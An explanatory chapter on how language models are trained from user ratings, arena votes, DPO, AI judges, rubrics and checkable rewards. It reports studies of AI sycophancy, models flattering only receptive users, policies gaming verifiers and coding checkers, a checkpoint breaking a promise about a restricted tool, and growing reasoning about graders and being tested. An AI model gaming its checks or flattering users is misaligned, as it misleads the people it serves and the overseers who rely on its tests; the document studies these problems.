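The developer of a released chatbot can also collect judgements from its users, either by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response or by occasionally showing two responses and asking which one the user prefers. Users write their own prompts and know what they wanted, which a paid labeller has to guess. But they get no instructions, nobody screens them, and they decide for themselves whether to rate anything.

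Voluntary ratings can misrepresent how many people liked a response. Suppose 90% of readers like a plain answer and 70% like a dramatic one. Only 1% of those who like the plain answer press thumbs up, compared with 4% of those who like the dramatic one. For each answer, 5% of those who dislike it press thumbs down. Thumbs up then make up 64% of the plain answer's ratings and 65% of the dramatic one's, so the two look about equally popular.

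A thumbs rating also covers only one response. A labeller compares responses to the same prompt, but a reward model trained on thumbs ratings has to learn from responses to different prompts, and it may attribute a high rating to the response when the cause was an easy question or a cheerful user. Asking users to choose between two responses avoids this problem and produces the same kind of data as a labeller's comparison.

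With either method, users usually rate advice before they have tried it. Someone who asks how to confront a manager can judge at once whether the answer is encouraging. They may find out a week later that the advice was bad, but few people would go back to change the rating.

Developers also can't check users' consistency the way they can check a labeller's. By January 2024, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models, had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people. That is an average of fewer than three votes each, but a basic check with repeated items needs at least 15 repeats per person.

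### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that was clearly more sycophantic than the one it replaced. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Most of the details come from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two public statements.

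OpenAI trains its models against several weighted reward signals at once, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and two proposed changes each add 0.6 points to the flattering reply's score. With either change alone, the honest reply still leads by 0.4 points. At β = 0.1, a fully optimised policy that started out equally likely to give either reply would give the honest one 98% of the time. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, and the policy would give the honest one 12% of the time.

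Before release, the updated model generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its deployment tests measured it. The company launched the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

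The A/B test was weak evidence because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A policy trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if its advice has not improved. Using such a test is like checking the policy with a second reward model fitted to the same labels.

OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

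OpenAI was more certain about what it had changed than about why the model became sycophantic:

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI stated it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs data | As a fact |
| The changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | As its belief |
| Thumbs data amplified the shift | As likely, because user feedback can favour agreeable responses |
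| Memory made sycophancy worse | It saw this in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation: the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither statement includes the weights of the reward signals or the result of training the same model without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem the thumbs data caused.

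### How people rate flattering responses

Controlled experiments provide better evidence that people reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people. On general advice questions, the models endorsed the action 48% more often than people, who endorsed it 39% of the time. (The paper's charts suggest these gaps are in percentage points.) In 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

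The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version affirmed what the participant had done, and the other disapproved. Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read one reply. Across the experiments, participants rated the affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, those who used the affirming version were also 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

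In the live chats, people who talked to the affirming chatbot were 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A reward model fitted to their quality ratings would learn to favour the replies that made them less willing to make amends. Participants often described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair", so asking users to rate honesty might not help much. Making the replies warmer or more neutral had no significant effect on how right people felt, which suggests toning down the language would not fix the problem either.

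The experiments compared approval only with disapproval. Replies the researchers meant to be neutral often came across as approval, so the results don't show how people would rate a reply that helped them without taking a side. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers did not train a model on the ratings.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude.ai, looking for conversations that might disempower users in ways they would regret. Such conversations were relatively rare, but those flagged as moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. On invented prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher, so adding such a model to the reward would not reliably offset the users' ratings. The researchers note that some people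 may want to defer to the assistant.

A policy can also learn to flatter only the users who reward it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained a model on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of them gave positive feedback to harmful responses, the model learned to recognise those users from the conversation and behaved normally with everyone else. If the thumbs-up rate among that 2% rose from 50% to 100%, the overall thumbs-up rate would rise by only one point, which would look like a small improvement.

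*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed a chatbot's flattery, stopped chatting with it and used it only for practical tasks. If such people also stop rating conversations, the remaining ratings will come increasingly from people who like being flattered.

### Votes on question-and-answer sites

Social platforms are another large source of user judgements, but their votes reward different qualities. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked each answer's votes against those for other answers to the same question. They also asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of engagement, then scored samples of the platform and model answers for explicit logic, emotional appeal and memorable expression.

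When targeting higher engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Real answers with more emotional appeal and expression tended to get more votes, while those with more explicit logic tended to get slightly fewer. A predictor fitted to the models' answers had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the target level on other generated answers, but a correlation of −0.07 with engagement on real answers.

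People judged differently when they saw two answers side by side. Asked which answer they would like or endorse, 100 annotators preferred the generated one to a real one in 60.4% of 134 comparisons, even though they nearly always thought the real one looked more human. Site votes also depend on who wrote an answer and when, and the study did not include chatbot ratings. Still, the result gives developers a reason not to treat site votes as a substitute for side-by-side choices.

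### Training on arena votes

Arena votes are closer to labellers' comparisons because each visitor sees two responses to the same prompt. NVIDIA used them for the reward model behind Nemotron 3 Super. But their biases can differ from those of paid labels. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison, Chatbot Arena voters favoured responses that agreed with users' invalid moral claims far more than Anthropic's labellers did.

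*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when AI agents act as developers and train on such votes. Ten agents, each running on a different frontier model, trained assistants from the same base model. Visitors then compared the assistants. Each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own assistant and had three more days to improve it.

After adjustment for length and formatting, eight of the ten assistants improved against a fixed reference model. The median gain across all ten was 28 points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to about 54%. But the agents also had extra time and computing power, and no comparison group worked without the votes, so the experiment can't show how much the votes helped.

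A few hundred votes are also very few for fitting a reward model. Gao and colleagues' simulated reward models needed far more to do much better than chance. One agent in the arena study used a reward model that agreed with the votes about as well as answer length did. But the records helped agents find problems such as incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition.

Length was an obvious shortcut because the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. A reward model that could detect only which answer was longer would learn from these votes to give that answer a bonus of 0.94 points. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer responses.

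The assistant that gained most, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose 172 points against the reference while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Some of that gain was probably real, since a 61-token answer can leave out a lot. Another assistant gained 98 points with almost no change in length.

Approval and safety did not always improve together. The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters, while its score on a test of harmful compliance rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Three other assistants became safer on the same test. The agents' instructions did not mention safety, and people who vote on answers to their own questions may rarely see how an assistant handles a dangerous request.

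*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) shows how closely votes follow presentation in a larger dataset of 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The paper estimates how each feature of a response was associated with winning, controlling for the other features and the model that wrote the response.

| Feature | Change in odds of winning per standard deviation |
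|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% |
| More bold text | +11.0% |
| Greater length | +8.3% |

An 11% increase in the odds turns an even match into a 52.6% chance of winning. In conversations with only one user message before the vote, the increase in the odds for bold text was 15.8%, compared with 3.1% in longer conversations. Users decide whether to continue, so this difference doesn't show that longer conversations make people care less about formatting. Position on the screen had no detectable effect, with the first model winning 49.9% of the votes.

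A developer can fit these style bonuses separately and leave them out of the score, as ODIN does with length, but this carries the same risk of discarding signs of quality. Adjusting the French ranking for all the measured features moved 36 of its 116 models by at least ten places, but did not bring it closer to independent tests of capability. The ranking's correlation with one broad index of benchmarks was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together.

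The right correction for style also depends on the prompt, which a single correction would ignore. *VibeCheck* (2024) found that responses with humour and emotional language tended to win on writing tasks in Chatbot Arena but lose on science and technical tasks, where logical rigour mattered most.

### Finding failures through user ratings

User ratings cover requests that a labelling team might never think to include. Chatbot Arena's conversations spanned more than 100 languages, although 77% were in English. Ratings can also show what people have started using a product for. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

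Large numbers of ratings can reveal small changes quickly. If about 80% of ratings are thumbs up and each version has 50,000 ratings, a difference of one percentage point is about four standard errors from zero. The developer couldn't tell from that difference whether the change was good, but would have a reason to read some of the conversations.

Thumbs-downs are especially useful for choosing which conversations to examine, because they usually mean that something went wrong. A developer can sample conversations that received them, add some that received thumbs-ups, and have trained labellers compare new responses to the same prompts, with instructions and time to check facts. Including the thumbs-ups matters because users may never complain about a flattering response.

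### Safeguards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that it would:

- block a launch over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B results looked good
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing
- consider an early trial in which volunteers could give direct feedback
- improve its offline tests and A/B experiments.

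These are commitments from 2025, and the statements give no evidence of how well they work. The first would have made a difference in April, when experts had doubts but OpenAI's numbers were good.

Arena projects in 2026 checked the votes themselves. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the visitor had enough time to read both answers, and they planted comparisons in which one answer was off topic. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes passed the checks. Visitors could also vote for a tie or mark both answers as bad, so they didn't have to endorse a poor answer. These checks remove careless votes, but they don't remove votes from careful readers who like flattery.

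OpenAI also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This could help if the measure reflects whether the advice turned out well, but many products measure whether users come back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for example, trained on heart reactions to chatbot responses, partly because these reactions were associated with retention and engagement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people more likely to say they would return, so rewarding retention could strengthen the bias toward flattery. A developer could instead ask a sample of users a few weeks later what they did with the advice and whether they would still rate it the same way.

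## Replacing human comparisons with AI judges, rubrics or checkable answers

Paid comparisons and user ratings both record what a person liked. Developers can replace part of that process with AI judges, rubrics or checkable answers, but each of these still depends on some of the factors described earlier.

| Substitute | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | The separate reward model | The comparisons, with their labellers, screen and prompts |
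| LLM judge | The labeller | The instructions and the choice of pairs |
| Reward model that reasons first | The unexplained score | Preference labels as the training target |
| Rubric | The single overall verdict | Somebody's choice of criteria, and a judge to apply them |
| Program or answer key | Any opinion about the response | The choice of tasks and the design of the check |

### Direct preference optimisation

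Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, in which the best policy equals the starting policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x). Solving that equation for the score, then putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss, gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

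$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction. Training then needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to responses already in the dataset.

Suppose the policy has become four times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the gap is 0.1 × log 8, or 0.21, and the predicted preference is only 55%. A predicted preference of 73% would require a factor of about 22,000 instead of 8.

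DPO learns the same shortcuts a reward model would. If two responses differ only in length and labellers choose the longer one 65% of the time, DPO trains the policy to favour length exactly as strongly as it would after full optimisation against a reward model fitted to the same labels.

The loss also constrains only the difference between the two terms. A policy can reduce it by making the preferred response 2.7 times less likely and the rejected one 60,000 times less likely. The lost probability moves to other responses, which may include ones that nobody compared. Most datasets also have a single label per pair, so the recorded preference is 100% and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The experiments with GPT-4 as the gold judge found that DPO policies over-optimise too.

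With no separate reward model to test, an auditor can instead compute β log(π/π₀) for any response and treat it as a score. The auditor can then measure the score's accuracy on held-out data, test whether rewording changes it, and check whether it favors longer responses.

### AI feedback and LLM judges

An LLM judge's prompt contains the labelling instructions, the user's request and one or two responses, and the judge returns a choice or a grade. Developers can train a reward model on its choices, a method called AI feedback, or use its grades directly as the reward.

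An AI judge doesn't tire, and after a policy change the developer can edit the judge's prompt and relabel the whole dataset. But someone still has to write down what "better" means, and longer guidelines made the labels slightly worse in the *AIR* experiments. The labels also cover only the prompts and responses that the developer chose.

Replacing many labellers with one AI judge makes errors more uniform. Some of the biases of a hundred people cancel out, but a single judge applies the same biases to every pair. If it picks the longer of two equally good responses 65% of the time, collecting 100,000 of its labels gives a more precise estimate of that bias without reducing it. Position bias is easier to remove, because the developer can have the judge compare each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict.

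Wu tested whether AI judges keep the same verdict when questioned about it. Fifteen models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, compared 200 pairs of responses. Wu then continued the conversation, sometimes misstating the judge's choice and sometimes stating it correctly but pressing the judge to change it.

| What remained in the conversation | What the judge was told | How often it gave way |
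|---|---|---|
| Its choice and its reasoning | That it had chosen the other response | At most 1.5% in nine models, and 4.1% to 33.0% in the other six |
| Its choice alone | That it had chosen the other response | Significantly more often in four models and less often in one |
| Its choice and its reasoning | The truth, with explicit pressure | A median of 91.4% across 13 models |

Two models are missing from the last row because the version of the procedure used for them had a flaw. Removing the reasoning had its largest reported effect on DeepSeek-R1, which accepted the false account 1.5% of the time with its reasoning in view and 51.7% of the time without it. Six models corrected nearly every false account with or without the reasoning.

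Wu concludes that some judges only check the claim against their earlier text, while others reread the responses. Deference could also explain DeepSeek-R1's result, because its earlier choice, just a single letter, was still in the conversation, and rereading it would have been enough to correct the mistake. Judges were more likely to accept a false account when their first preference was weak.

In an ordinary labelling run, the judge gives one verdict and nobody argues with it, so the 91.4% figure is not an error rate for AI labels. The figure matters more when the judge can be exposed to persuasion during training. A policy might end a response with a remark that any expert would rate it highly, and if the remark raises the grade, reinforcement learning will make such remarks more common. Developers can start a fresh conversation for every comparison and keep their own expectations out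 of the prompt. They can also add such remarks to some responses and check whether the grades rise.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

Some reward models write an assessment before giving a verdict. *Omni-Reward* trains one of these by reinforcement learning on roughly 9,500 preference pairs, or 3% of its dataset. It also trains a standard Bradley–Terry model on all 317,000 pairs.

The project also gave its reward models a written criterion as an extra input, so they could rank the same two responses differently for a reader who wants brevity and one who wants detail. For each training example, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favoured one response in an existing pair, and three other language models checked that the preference label followed from the criterion. The reward models no longer depend on one fixed idea of a good response, but their training labels depend on how language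 models interpret the criteria.

On the project's own benchmark, the trained reward model was 73.7% accurate when one response had to win and 65.4% accurate when ties were allowed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024, scored 66.5% as a judge with ties allowed. When the criterion was explicit, specialised training gave no advantage over a strong general model on this test.

Reviewers can check a judge's written assessment, but that assessment may not be what determined the verdict. *R-Align* found that a judge can pick the right response for a bad reason. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiments, reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs, yet the policies trained with them usually reached lower peak performance. Assessments of the same response also vary from one sample to the next. Averaging four independent assessments halves this random variation but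 takes four times the compute, and it doesn't reduce any consistent bias.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of narrower questions. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A rubric for answers about removing a wine stain from a wool carpet might give 3 points for recommending a cleaner that is safe for wool, 2 for saying to blot rather than rub, 1 for suggesting a test on a hidden patch, and 1 for staying under 150 words. OpenAI's rule-based rewards apply a similar idea to safety.

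| Response | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a recipe using cool water and wool detergent, and says to blot | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| "Use a wool-safe cleaner, blot gently and test a hidden patch first" | 7 of 7 | 1.00 |
| Recommends bleach, with blotting and a patch test | 4 of 7 | 0.57 |

The second response meets every criterion without telling the reader what to use. A policy trained on this rubric would learn to restate the criteria in general terms. Requiring a named product or mixture closes that loophole, though the policy may find another. Following the third response would ruin the carpet, but the response still earns more than half the points because its minor merits offset this serious fault. The developer can prevent this by setting the reward to zero whenever a response fails an essential criterion.

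Rufus-Air shows that a rubric can work well when the task is narrow. In the stage that trained instruction following, Chang and colleagues used a language model with rubrics as the reward. The policy's score rose from 90.5 to 94.5 on IFEval, from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench, and from 31.1 to 55.8 on Multi-challenge, which tests longer conversations. IFEval and IFBench use programs to check whether a response obeys its constraints, so a lenient judge can't explain the gains on those two benchmarks.

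The team saw no serious reward hacking in this stage. They suggest that instruction following was close to what the policy already did, which left little opportunity to exploit the judge. But they did not train a matching policy against a conventional reward model, so we can't conclude from the gains that the rubric was the better reward. Mu and colleagues made a similar comparison for safety, and rule-based rewards scored higher on F1 than human labels. Both results provide little evidence about essays or personal advice, where the important qualities are harder to list.

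### Checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a response with a program or an answer key. Lambert describes the training as very similar to RLHF, except that the reward model becomes optional. A mathematics answer might score 1 for matching the key and 0 otherwise, while code might score 1 for passing its tests. Length and flattery don't raise the score by themselves, and labellers don't have to choose between two responses.

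People still decide which tasks to include and what counts as success. An answer key that checks only the final number gives full marks to a correct answer reached through a faulty proof. It also doesn't reward clear explanations, so the developer needs another signal for those.

Simple right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing. If the policy has a 10% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Subtracting a penalty c for wrong answers changes the sum. With probability p of being right, guessing pays only when

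$$p-(1-p)\,c>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, and a penalty of 4 raises that threshold to 80%. The right penalty depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, which can't be determined from an answer key.

A policy can also pass a check without doing the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied problems in which a model has to infer a logical rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR systematically stopped looking for a general rule and instead listed the correct label for each example. If objects 1, 4 and 6 are the red ones, "objects 1, 4 and 6" classifies the given set as accurately as "red objects", so a program that checks only those labels accepts both. Testing both answers on unseen objects would show which one is a general rule.

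Coding tests have similar weaknesses. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and, for comparison, one secure checker. One exploitable checker computes the expected output from the same inputs that it passed to the submitted code, so the code can replace those inputs with an easy case and return the answer to that case. A developer can use a similar design by keeping a second, stricter checker out of training. If the share of programs that pass the training checker rises while the share that pass the stricter one doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the training checker.

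### Reward-seeking

A policy that passes every check without cheating may have learned to follow the user's intention, or it may have learned to do whatever the grader rewards. The two are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) provides evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reasoning about graders. It examined a part of o3's training that aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. During this part, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about scoring or oversight rose in both alignment and capability tests. It also rose in a test where the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't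 account for the increase.

Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore measured behaviour. They changed what a model believed about its grader and recorded whether its actions changed:

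- They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
- They fine-tuned one copy of the model on those documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
- They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style in question.

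The opposing authority is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too. In early trials with a single authority, models trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a style and likewise concluded that the leadership must endorse it.

The team tested the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the team correctly identified which authority each model had been trained to please. It also applied the method to the open model gpt-oss-120b. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for a version that had been through reward-hacking training.

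They then applied it to checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over other authorities generally rose, while its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

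| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only under that belief would have thought training had improved the model. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a second honesty test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

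These results describe checkpoints without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the two sets of documents could favour one authority. The effect of later safety training is unclear. In a log-falsification test, OpenAI found that reasoning about oversight or scoring fell from 54.9% of responses in the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model's motives had changed or it had only stopped writing about oversight. On an impossible coding task, reasoning about oversight or scoring fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

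*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the behavioural test on a small scale with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no increase in reward-seeking. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so the result doesn't refute the original finding, but it is evidence that checkable rewards don't automatically produce reward-seeking.

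The replication did not repeat OpenAI's study of written reasoning, where Olmo 3 looks more like o3. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (2026) found that statements about being evaluated were very rare during pretraining, became more common with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with DPO and increased again with RLVR. They were roughly twice as common in a version with about three more weeks of RLVR. A model can evidently mention evaluation more often without doing more of what it thinks the grader wants.

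Developers could run both kinds of measurement on checkpoints during training. Using the written reasoning as a training target is riskier. OpenAI warns that penalising such thoughts may teach the model to hide them.

### Combining the signals

Developers now use several of these signals on the same model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November talk (Lambert, 2026), divides current practice into supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences and RLVR. It describes many rounds of training in which a reward model or an LLM judge scores new responses, and developers then update the policy using DPO, PPO or a selection of the best responses.

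Signals must be on a common scale before they are added into one reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a reward model's scores for the same prompt range over 8 points. A wrong answer that scores 2 points higher for its style would beat a correct one, and the answer key would have little influence.

Rufus-Air avoids this problem by using the signals mostly in separate stages. Chang and colleagues trained reasoning and coding first, with checkable rewards, then instruction following with the rubric judge. They followed these with three stages for agents that use tools, and finished with RLHF. They ordered the stages by how easily a policy could exploit each reward. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super also finishes with RLHF.

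The order of the training stages doesn't protect what the policy has already learned, because every stage changes the same parameters. Even a checkable reward can have mixed effects. During Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 5.3 points, but scores on two mathematics competitions fell by 2.8 and 2.6. These falls may mean little, because each competition has only 30 problems and both falls are smaller than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth. The team compared the results of every reinforcement learning stage with the checkpoint it started from, which at least makes such changes visible.

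Rufus-Air beat the official release built on the same base model on every benchmark the team reported except creative writing. On that benchmark, it won 53.0% of comparisons against a common baseline even after the gain from RLHF, while the official release won 60.3%. None of the earlier reinforcement learning stages had a reward for good prose.
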